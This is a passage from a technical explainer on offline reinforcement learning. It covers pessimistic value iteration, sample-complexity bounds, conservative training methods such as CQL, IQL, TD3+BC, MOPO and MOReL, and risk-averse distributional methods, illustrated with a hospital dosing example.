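Here the average is over the next states that a∗ leads to. Repeating the inequality until the last step adds up the gaps along the best policy's own path, and each gap is at most 2Γ_h. Since U₁ is at least V̂₁,

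V∗₁ − U₁ ≤ 2 E_{π∗}[Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H)]

The learned policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur. If the best policy incurred a penalty of 0.02 at each of ten steps, the shortfall would be at most 0.4 out of a possible return of 10.

Without the penalties, the gaps could be negative wherever the estimates are too high, and the learned policy would favor the actions there. Subtracting the penalties removes this source of loss and leaves the uncertainty about the best policy's path, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty.

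Records of bad decisions do not loosen the bound, so a policy learned from a mediocre behaviour policy's data can be much better than the behaviour policy. The same derivation also works with any other policy in place of the best one. V̂₁, which can be computed from the data, is a lower confidence bound on the learned policy's average return. The right-hand side of the inequality cannot be computed in the same way because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

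The bound holds however the doctors choose doses, even if they change their habits in response to earlier results. But it requires each reward and next state to depend only on the recorded state and action, so it does not cover a doctor who acts on something that affects recovery but is missing from the chart.

The penalties do not limit bad luck in a single episode. If δ is 0.05 and the hospital repeated its data collection many times, the penalties would cover the errors in at least 95% of the resulting datasets. Of the patients who receive the treatment with a 60% success rate, 40% still do not recover. Suppose another treatment, also with 10,000 patients, gave every patient an outcome worth 0.59. The two penalties would be equal, and the pessimistic rule would choose the riskier 60% treatment. As data accumulate, the penalties shrink towards zero and the rule approaches ordinary maximisation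 of the average.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

The bound depends on how many records lie along the best policy's path. The concentrability coefficient C∗ summarises this in one number. Let d∗(s, a) be the share of all decisions in which the best policy would be in state s and take action a, with later decisions counting for less if there is discounting. Let d^μ(s, a) be that combination's share of the data. Then

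C∗ = max over s, a of d∗(s, a) / d^μ(s, a)

If the data come from the best policy itself, C∗ is 1. If the best policy would give a high dose to patients with a racing heart in 2% of its decisions, but only 0.1% of the records contain this decision, C∗ is at least 20. If no record contains it, C∗ is infinite.

Earlier theory usually required a bound on the same ratio for every possible policy. In the hospital with 101 treatments, the best treatment accounts for 10,000 of the 10,100 records, so C∗ is 1.01. For a policy that always uses one of the rare treatments, the ratio is 10,100. A learner without penalties might choose that policy, so its guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might choose, while a pessimistic learner's guarantee requires data that cover only one good policy.

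In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) notes that an infinite C∗ rules out consistent improvement without further assumptions. The learner can still compete with the policies the data cover.

### How much data pessimism needs

Theorists usually judge a learning rule by its loss on the problem where it does worst. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss, ignoring constant factors and often logarithms. The table lists proven results for N records from Rashidinejad and colleagues and from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022), leaving out constants and logarithms. Each worst case is over problems with a given C∗.

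| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic rule | Least worst-case loss of any rule |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision, C∗ at least 2 | √(C∗/N) | √(C∗/N) |
| S states (two or more), one decision | √(S(C∗−1)/N) + S/N | The same |
| Many decisions, Hoeffding penalty (Rashidinejad and colleagues) | √(SC∗/((1−γ)⁵N)) | At least √(S(C∗−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |
| Many decisions, Bernstein penalty (Li and colleagues) | √(SC∗/((1−γ)³N)) | The same, with a slightly smaller coefficient in place of C∗ |

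The improvement in the last row comes from a tighter penalty. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the whole possible range of the next state's value, while Bernstein's inequality uses its variance, which is often much smaller. Suppose γ is 0.95, so that the horizon is 20 steps and the largest possible return is 20. With 1,000 states and C∗ = 5, the Hoeffding-based result needs about 16 billion records to come within 1 of the best return, and the Bernstein-based result needs about 40 million. These numbers are rough because they leave out constants and logarithms. In the worst case, no method can do much better than the Bernstein-based one.

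Li and colleagues also removed a condition on the size of the dataset. For episodes of H steps, one earlier algorithm needed more than about H⁹SC∗ records to reach the best rate, which is a billion times SC∗ when H is ten. Their algorithm has the best rate at any accuracy, and needs about H⁴SC∗/ε² records for a loss of ε.

When the data come from near-experts, so that C∗ is almost 1, the pessimistic rule's loss falls in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, even if the algorithm is given no information about the data's quality. If there is only one state and the best action supplies more than half of the records, imitating the data by choosing the most common action makes the loss shrink even faster, exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty matches both this rate and the one in the table's first row.

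With several states, however, choosing the most common action can fail. If C∗ is 1.2, the most common action may be wrong for a fifth of patients, and more data from the same doctors will not correct the error.

### Greedy and optimistic rules

Worst-case results do not always favour pessimism. Xiao and colleagues studied one-step problems in which the number of records for each action is fixed. They compared rules that choose the action with the highest value of

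observed average + c/√(number of records)

The rule is pessimistic when c is negative, optimistic when c is positive, and greedy when c = 0, meaning that it picks the action with the highest average. For every c within the usual confidence range, the rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

This result is compatible with the example with 101 treatments because the two allow different worst cases. Xiao and colleagues let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest records, so no rule has a useful guarantee when an action has only one record. Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C∗, so the best action must have a reasonable share of the data. Under that assumption, pessimism has a small loss, while the greedy rule's loss can stay at almost 0.3. The case for pessimism therefore depends on believing that the people who produced the data often chose well.

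Optimism can do better than pessimism when the behaviour policy rarely took good actions. Suppose doctors have thoroughly tested every poor treatment and barely tried the good ones. A pessimistic rule then picks the best of the poor treatments, while an optimistic rule picks one of the good ones. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found pessimism best when the behaviour policy mostly took the best or tenth-best action, and optimism best when it rarely took the good actions. With two actions, each approach did better half the time.

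Pessimism does better as the number of actions grows. Suppose two of five doses, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other three have one record each. Then, with probability at least 0.9, the pessimistic rule has a smaller guaranteed loss than the optimistic rule.

Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule does about as well as possible on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions. On each problem, a rule that leans towards the better action does extremely well, but no single rule can match that performance on both. On at least one of the two, the ratio between its loss and that of the better-suited rule grows without limit as data accumulate.

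They proposed a finer criterion, which divides a rule's loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if we already knew which action was best. The pessimistic rule's ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records, while the greedy and optimistic rules' ratios can grow faster. This standard is reasonable where the good options are well documented, but it follows so closely from the 2Γ(a∗) bound that it is more a description of what pessimism does well than an independent argument for it.

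The best policy changes if loss is averaged over problems instead of measured in the worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that if a prior distribution describes which problems are likely, no policy has a smaller average loss than the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest expected reward given the prior and the data. In the hospital example, suppose every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior. One success in one trial then gives an expected rate of 2/3, and the greedy policy switches away from the well-tested treatment. If the prior is instead as strong as having already seen ten successes and ten failures, the expected rate is 11/21, or about 0.52, and the policy keeps the well-tested treatment. A good prior can therefore replace the penalty, which still works when no good prior is available.

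### Large state spaces

Counting records works only when states repeat. Two patients almost never have identical charts, so a learner has to generalise from similar ones.

Jin and colleagues solved this for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Write φ(s, a) for the features of a state and action, and Λ for the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records at the same step. The penalty is then

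Γ(s, a) = c √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The square root is small if earlier records contain plenty of variation in the direction of φ(s, a), even if none of them contains the same state. The scale c is about dH, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its loss is at least a constant times the sum of these square roots along the best policy's path. Pessimism is therefore optimal up to the factor c.

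Most learners use a more general class of functions, such as all the Q-functions that a neural network can represent. In ordinary prediction, a learner can usually succeed if the class contains the right function and the data cover the cases of interest. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that these two conditions are not enough for offline reinforcement learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

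In their examples, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return on at least one of the problems. This holds even though there are only two actions and the function class has only two members, which include the correct Q-function of every policy. The coverage ratio is also at most 16 for all policies, a much stronger condition than a small C∗. With a trillion states, the threshold is 10,000 records times a constant, and it grows without bound as the number of states increases.

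The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. They create misleading correlations with the reachable states, and a small sample is not enough to tell reachable and unreachable states apart. Hospital data come from actual treatment, so they contain no unreachable states, but a second theorem covers data from a mixture of policies. For such data, the number of records must grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage ratio or the horizon.

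A common extra assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Jiang and Xie explain why learners need an assumption like this. Checking whether a function f satisfies the Bellman equation means comparing f(s, a) with the true average of the target, r + γf(s′, a′), but each record shows only one next state. The squared difference therefore includes the target's random variation, which depends on f, so minimising it can favour a wrong function whose targets vary little. The usual correction subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. This works only if the class contains the function that gives their true average.

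*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) assumes Bellman completeness and replaces the penalty at each state and action with a single worst case for each policy. The method keeps every value function that roughly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data and scores the policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives at the start of the episode. It then picks the policy with the highest score.

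Penalties at each state can add up errors that no single consistent function would make everywhere, so using a single worst-case function is often less cautious. This approach has a guarantee that requires only Bellman completeness, an assumption under which penalties at each state have no guarantee. For linear functions and a small number of actions, it also needs about d times less data than an earlier method that used penalties. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method for neural networks, lowers the values of poorly covered actions through its training loss.

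Steier considers the worst-case data requirement for a small, finite set of states settled by Li and colleagues' result. Much less is settled for large state spaces. Jiang and Xie say the nature of Bellman completeness is still debated. Adding functions to a class can break completeness, so a larger network is not necessarily safer, which makes it hard to choose between models. Steier adds that practitioners can rarely check whether completeness holds, and that sharp results are lacking for the common case where the function class does not contain the correct function.

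## Conservative training objectives for neural networks

Pessimistic value iteration computes its penalties from either a count of matching records or a known set of features. A neural network provides neither, so practical methods use substitutes. Some lower the values of unfamiliar actions, some keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and some learn a simulator from the data and penalise states and actions where the simulator may be wrong.

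Researchers usually test these methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that come mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The "medium" datasets contain data from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" datasets contain everything recorded while that policy was learning, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix its data with an expert's.

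### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

λ E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ μ(a|s) Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

In the first part, log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is roughly the gap between the highest Q-value in a state and the average Q-value of the actions in the dataset. The second part is the usual squared error between the Q-value and the Bellman target.

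Suppose the network assigns a value of 0.6 to each of four doses and 0.9 to a fifth, which no doctor gave. The penalty's slope with respect to each dose's value is that dose's share of Σ exp Q minus its share of the data. For the fifth dose this is 0.25 − 0, so the penalty lowers its value. For a dose that doctors gave 40% of the time it is 0.19 − 0.40, so the penalty raises its value. The squared error resists these changes, but only for doses in the record. If the penalty's weight λ is 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and if λ is very large, the policy mostly copies the doctors.

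The main theorem concerns a slightly different version, in which the average value under the current policy π replaces log Σ exp. Assume that Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

Q(s, a) = target − λ ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose doctors chose one dose 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. With λ = 0.1, the value of the rarer dose falls by 0.1 × (0.5/0.2 − 1) = 0.15. The value of the common dose rises by 0.0375, because the policy uses it less than the doctors did. On average, the policy's value falls by about 0.056.

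This average reduction, λ Σₐ π(a|s)(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1), is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals μ. The Bellman equation adds up the reductions along the policy's future path. Sampling errors can raise the estimate, so λ must exceed a threshold, which is lower when there are more records. With a large enough λ, the policy's estimated value in every recorded state is, with high probability, at most its true value.

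The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to each Q-value, as the common dose in the example shows. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a version without the second term of the penalty, which puts every Q-value below its true value. This version reduces each Q-value by λπ/μ instead of λ(π/μ − 1), so it lowers the policy's value by an extra λ at every step, or 100λ in total when γ is 0.99. They prefer to bound only the average because that is all training uses. But if the policy moves quickly towards an overvalued dose, the average under the new policy may be too high, so their theorem for the full algorithm requires the policy to change slowly.

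Besides assuming a table, the proof also makes the demanding assumption that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every recorded state, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. As π approaches μ, the reduction shrinks towards zero, so the λ needed to outweigh sampling error grows without limit.

CQL's penalty also differs from the lower confidence bounds in the theory of pessimism because it depends on how rare an action is in the data, rather than how uncertain its value is. If doctors gave a dose in 1% of a million similar cases, the 10,000 records make its average result well known, but a policy that always gives this dose still has a penalty of 99λ. More data reduces the penalty only if someone also lowers λ, which is hard to choose without live trials. The dependence on rarity may explain why CQL did worse on two simulated robots in *Reducing Conservativeness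 Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as the share of random actions mixed into expert data increased.

Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear functions and to a class of very wide neural networks that behave almost linearly in training, but they leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work. In their experiments on three hopper datasets, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 below the true returns, and those of the version that lowers every Q-value were 23 to 157 below. The bound therefore held in these experiments, and CQL was less cautious than the other version, as the theory predicts.

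Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, besides applying the penalty, the CQL code first trains the policy by imitation, changes the network's architecture, and picks the best of several sampled actions during testing. When they removed such additions, scores fell considerably on many datasets. The lower-bound theorem does not justify any of these additions. CODAC, a later method, extends CQL to whole distributions of returns.

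### Staying near the recorded actions

A policy that takes only familiar actions does not need accurate values for the others. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in the paper that named extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those recorded for a given state, samples several candidates, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. A tabular version provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, if each action always has the same result and the dataset includes what happened next from every state it reaches. The proof motivates the neural-network version but does not cover it. The generative model can produce a dose that no doctor would give, and the Q-function may then overvalue it.

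Fujimoto and Gu wanted something simpler. They started from TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques, and added one term for imitation, also called behaviour cloning. With λ as the weight of the penalty, their method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises

E[ Q(s, π(s))/q̄ − λ (π(s) − a)² ]

Here a is the recorded action and q̄ is the average absolute Q-value. Scaling by q̄ keeps the balance between the two terms the same if the units of reward change. The default setting corresponds to λ = 0.4. The method also rescales the state features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

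No theorem supports TD3+BC, and Fujimoto and Gu argue that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance from the data over another. But the squared distance that TD3+BC uses can favor actions absent from the data. If half the doctors give no drug and half give a full dose, the penalty is smallest at half a dose.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never computes the value of an unrecorded action during value training. It learns a second function, V(s), which estimates the value of a good recorded action in state s, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. To fit V, it minimises

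E[ w (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. The result is called an expectile. If doctors used two doses equally often and their Q-values are 0.2 and 0.8, V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5, 0.74 at τ = 0.9 and 0.794 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded dose.

Learning Q and V separately matters because Q has already averaged over chance. If the method took a high expectile of the outcomes themselves, a dose with one lucky recovery would look good. But the separation is imperfect with a neural network, because most patients' exact conditions occur only once in the data. The "recorded doses" for a state are therefore doses given to similar patients, and the network determines which patients count as similar.

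IQL then trains its policy by weighted imitation, copying recorded actions with more weight on those whose Q-value is high compared with V.

### Penalising a learned model

Another approach is to use the data to fit a model of the environment that predicts the next state and the reward, and then train the policy inside the model. Without a penalty, the policy would exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a huge dose cures everyone, the policy will give huge doses.

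*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward r̂:

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be. Let J(π) be a policy's true average return, Ĵ(π) its return in the model, and U(π) the total discounted uncertainty that it meets there. Suppose that λU(π) is at least as large as the difference between J(π) and Ĵ(π) for every policy. Then the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies, for any other policy π,

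J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

This is the same argument as for the well-tested treatment, with model error in place of sampling error. The learned policy does almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The proof requires u to be an upper bound on the model's error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this error can't be calculated because the true dynamics are unknown. MOPO instead trains an ensemble of networks on the same data. Each network predicts a probability distribution over next states, and u is the largest predicted standard deviation. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes this as an aleatoric measure. It can therefore penalise a drug whose effects are variable but well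 documented, and fail to penalise one whose effects every network predicts wrongly with a small standard deviation.

*MOReL* (2020) classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, which labels a pair unknown if the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. MOReL differs most clearly from MOPO when one uncertain step leads to a much better state. MOPO penalizes that step, but the policy can still take it if the later reward is large enough, while MOReL ends the episode. MOReL's caution is justified if the test flags every pair for which the model is inaccurate, but an ensemble cannot guarantee that either.

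Newer methods still build on these two designs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops simulated episodes at uncertain steps and proves that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model whose HALT state gives a reward of 0. Ending an episode with zero reward is cautious only if the remaining rewards would have been positive. If a patient's remaining rewards are mostly negative, stopping can look like the best option. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that in practice MOPO often seems to fall short of expert performance, even when the dataset contains it.

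Ensembles can also estimate values directly. The learner trains N Q-networks from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their estimates, which is a kind of lower confidence bound. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten estimates would average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes two such methods, SAC-N and EDAC, among its standard algorithms. EDAC also trains the networks to differ from one another.

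The networks' errors are not independent, though, because they all learn from the same records, with the same gaps. In Kumar and colleagues' test on the three hopper datasets, the lowest estimate from 20 networks was too high by about 2,500, 24,000 and 885,000. Smaller ensembles were mostly worse. These ensembles lacked EDAC's extra training, but the results show that taking a minimum does not by itself produce a lower bound.

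### How much better than imitation?

Imitation is the natural baseline for all these methods, since it needs neither rewards nor value estimates. Fujimoto and Gu compared methods on 15 D4RL datasets, where imitation averaged a score of 40, CQL 51 and TD3+BC 65. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. The advantage over imitation came from the mixed and mediocre data. On expert data from a simulated cheetah, imitation scored 105 and CQL 82.

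Fujimoto and Gu also found that the performance of policies trained offline, including their own, varied greatly from one test episode to the next, whereas that of TD3 policies trained by live interaction usually did not. This matters for risk because a policy with a good average could still do very badly in some episodes.

More recent comparisons give a different ranking. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average scores across eight walking and running datasets of 54 for imitation, 66 for TD3+BC, 77 for IQL, 78 for CQL and 90 for the best newer method. But five of the eight CQL scores are identical to those in the 2020 CQL paper, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. D4RL's datasets have changed since then, and imitation scored 29 on hopper-medium in the 2020 paper but 53 in the 2025 one, so the old CQL scores may not be comparable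 with the newer ones.

The most successful descendant of TD3+BC is ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes ReBRAC as adding a penalty to the Q-targets and using larger networks, larger batches and layer normalisation. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the penalty on the policy generally matters far more than the one on the Q-targets. The gains over imitation are smaller when the robots' input is camera images. In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), imitation generally beat CQL, and ReBRAC was slightly better than imitation after tuning on each dataset.

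An industrial test shows how hard it can be to tell which method is better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compared three methods with an existing baseline, using logged data:

| Method | Change in estimated long-run value | Change in average immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | +23.0% | −114.2% |
| BCQ | +10.5% | +0.6% |
| TD3+BC | +9.9% | −2.9% |

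The change in CQL's immediate reward ranged from −226% to +17% across random seeds. Its policy may give up reward now for more later, but the long-run value is only an estimate from a learned Q-function. BCQ's gain looks smaller but was much more consistent across seeds.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that training with wrong rewards often does not ruin offline methods, as it should if they worked by maximising return. They trained about 16,000 policies using the true rewards, zero reward at every step, random rewards, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, a neural-network method related to Bellman-consistent pessimism.

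| Dataset | Imitation | True rewards | All zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC did better with no reward information than with the correct rewards because of how the recorded episodes end. An episode stops when the hopper falls, so longer episodes contain better hopping. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall. Falling then led outside the data, where a pessimistic learner estimates very low returns. The safest policy was therefore to stay within the data for as long as possible, which meant hopping well.

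Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that it is enough to learn a good policy from wrong rewards under three conditions. The data must cover the best policy, the algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic, and policies that stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, among others, but Li and colleagues do not list CQL or IQL. The effect fails when the conditions do not hold. For example, the simulated cheetah's episodes all have the same length, and ATAC did worse than imitation when trained on the cheetah's medium-expert data with wrong rewards.

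Two details weaken the result somewhat. Li and colleagues used simulator scores to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward, so the tuning relied on some information about the true reward. The rewards also don't explain every failure. On walker2d-medium, CQL's score fell from 81 to 2 when all rewards were zero, but it also scored 2 with the true rewards when the final steps of falls were missing.

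A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also testing with wrong rewards, to see how much the score depends on the correct ones. Hospital records end when patients recover as well as when they die, so a policy that merely stays within the data might keep patients in intensive care longer than necessary.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

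Most work on pessimism tries to improve the estimated values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether those values are what limits performance. In 15,488 runs, they varied the amount of data used to train the value function separately from the amount used to train the policy. This required methods that learn values first and a policy afterwards, such as IQL, so the results do not directly cover CQL.

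How values were turned into a policy often mattered more than how they were learned. Park and colleagues compared IQL's weighted imitation with a rule like TD3+BC's, which raises the Q-value directly while staying near the data. The TD3+BC-style rule did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with varied, poor-quality data, it scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99, although both used IQL's values. The main exception to the pattern was a large maze with rare rewards, where learning the values was the harder part.

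Weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions, while the other rule can go slightly beyond them. Weighted imitation can also waste data because its weights are exponential. A record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few records may determine the whole policy.

Park and colleagues then let policies trained offline continue learning through live interaction, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the policies' errors hardly changed on recorded states but fell on the states they reached themselves. Errors on those self-reached states also predicted performance best. So on these tasks, the offline policies were already about as good as they could get on recorded states.

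This is a problem for objectives such as CQL and TD3+BC, which penalise unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. They do not directly train the policy to act cautiously in the unfamiliar states it reaches once in use. MOPO and MOReL simulate new states, but Park and colleagues did not test either method.

They advise collecting data from a wide range of states, even if that means including worse actions. Li and colleagues found that varied data can hurt when the rewards are wrong, because they give the learner more ways to do badly while staying within the data. The two findings are compatible because varied data help when the reward is reliable, while narrow data from competent people protect the learner when it is not.

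### Language models and logged preferences

Developers also train language models on logged human choices between pairs of responses, and Jiang and Xie give a multi-round chatbot conversation and a course of treatment as examples of an episode. A reward model r̂, fitted to the recorded choices, scores each response, but unreliably for responses unlike those that people compared. The usual objective is therefore the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, typically the language model before preference training. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/λ). With λ = 0.1, overestimating a score by 1 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The penalty is much milder than CQL's. A policy that always gives a response the reference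 model produces once in a million times incurs a penalty of about 13.8λ, compared with 999,999λ under the CQL formula. Another option is to apply a value ensemble to rewards by training several reward models and using the lowest score, but this fails if the models share the same error. The reference model can stand in for the behaviour policy only if the logged responses came from a similar model. Otherwise, staying close to it does not keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

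## Cautious estimates of the whole range of outcomes

CQL and its relatives estimate only the average return of each action. To compare actions by CVaR, a learner must also estimate how low the returns are in the worst outcomes. Most risk-averse offline methods do this with a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

### Learning a distribution of returns

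Let Z(s, a) be the random return that follows action a in state s. A distributional critic usually represents it by its quantiles. A fraction τ of outcomes fall at or below the quantile z_τ(s, a), so z_0.5 is the median and z_0.1 is the upper boundary of the worst tenth.

The distribution obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) = r + γ Z(s′, a′)

The equals sign means both sides have the same distribution. In the earlier example, the high dose leads to a stable condition with probability 0.7 and to an irregular heartbeat with probability 0.3. If 90% of stable patients and 40% of those with an irregular heartbeat survive, then with one step of discounting the return is 0.99 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.74, as before, but the distribution also shows that the worst quarter of outcomes are all 0. CVaR at level 0.5 is (0.25 ×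 0 + 0.25 × 0.99)/0.5, or about 0.5.

A record contains only one outcome, so the critic needs a training loss that is smallest at a quantile. For an estimate z and an observed target y, the quantile loss is

τ(y − z) if y ≥ z, and (1 − τ)(z − y) if y < z

At τ = 0.1, the loss for an estimate that is too high is nine times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount. Suppose a fraction p of targets lie below the estimate z. Raising z slightly increases the loss in proportion to (1 − τ)p and reduces it in proportion to τ(1 − p). The two effects balance when p = τ, so the z that minimizes the loss is the quantile at level τ. Most programs round off the corner of the loss at zero, which makes training more stable.

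The target is r + γ z_τ′(s′, a′), where τ′ is another level, often random. The critic therefore learns from its own estimates, just as Q-learning does. Once it has learned the quantiles, CVaR is the average of the lowest ones:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of z_τ from τ = 0 to τ = α

In practice this is an average over the few levels below α. With 32 evenly spaced levels and α = 0.1, only three are below α.

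The learned distribution represents randomness in outcomes but not uncertainty due to limited data. If only two patients in the dataset received a drug and both did well, the critic learns a distribution with no bad outcomes. For actions that nobody took, its quantiles are extrapolations, and the policy can exploit them in the same way as overestimated Q-values. An offline method therefore has to add pessimism to the distributional critic.

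### O-RAAC: CVaR with imitation

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed their pessimism from BCQ, which considers only actions like the recorded ones. Their method, O-RAAC, trains three components together:

- The critic takes a state, an action and a level τ as input and predicts the quantile at that level.
- The imitator is a generative model that produces an action b resembling those recorded in state s.
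- The adjuster adds a small correction to b. Its training maximises the CVaR of the corrected action, which it estimates from eight quantiles at random levels between 0 and 0.1.

The final action is b + kξ(s, b), where ξ is the correction and k limits its size. At k = 0 the method is pure imitation. Near k = 1 the correction can move the action far from the data, and performance falls again. The best values of k were between 0.05 and 0.5 and differed between robots.

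In a simulated task that shows what the risk-averse objective does, a car starts from rest and has to travel a distance of 2.5. The car receives a reward of −10 at each step and 370 for reaching the goal. Whenever its speed is above 1 at a step, it also receives a penalty of 25 with probability 0.2.

| Learner | CVaR at level 0.1 | Average return | Steps to the goal | Steps above the speed limit |
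|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC (risk-averse) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 33 | 0 |
| D4PG (risk-neutral) | 15.6 | 79.8 | 24 | 13 |
| WCPG (risk-averse, assumes normally distributed returns) | 15.8 | 79.8 | 24 | 13 |

RAAC, which is O-RAAC without the imitator, accelerates to just below the limit and stays there. It never risks a penalty, so its CVaR equals its average. D4PG accelerates all the way, which is better on average but much worse in the worst tenth of runs. Because RAAC learned by driving the simulated car, the experiment tests the critic and the objective but not offline learning.

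WCPG is also designed to achieve a high CVaR, but its policy drives like the risk-neutral one. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that returns are normally distributed, which led it to underestimate the variance. The shape of the distribution cannot fully explain the result, because a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would give fast driving a CVaR of under 20, still far below 48.

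The offline tests used D4RL's simulated robots. Their movements are deterministic, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to the rewards. For example, the cheetah loses 70 reward with probability 0.1 at each step when it runs too fast, and the hopper loses 50 with the same probability when it leans too far. The table gives CVaR at level 0.1.

| Dataset | O-RAAC | Same method, maximising the average | O-RAAC without the imitator | Behaviour policy |
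|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 214 | 66 | −55 | 9 |
| Cheetah, expert | 595 | 556 | 3 | 100 |
| Walker, medium | 751 | 31 | 55 | −56 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 | 773 | 54 | 1,028 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 | 1,008 | 71 | 674 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 | 606 | 474 | 827 |

Removing the imitator ruined the results on every dataset, so risk aversion was no substitute for pessimism here. O-RAAC did better than its risk-neutral version throughout. It also had the higher average return on five of the six datasets, even though the risk-neutral version was designed to maximise that average. The risk-neutral version evidently failed to do so, and this failure accounts for part of the difference in CVaR.

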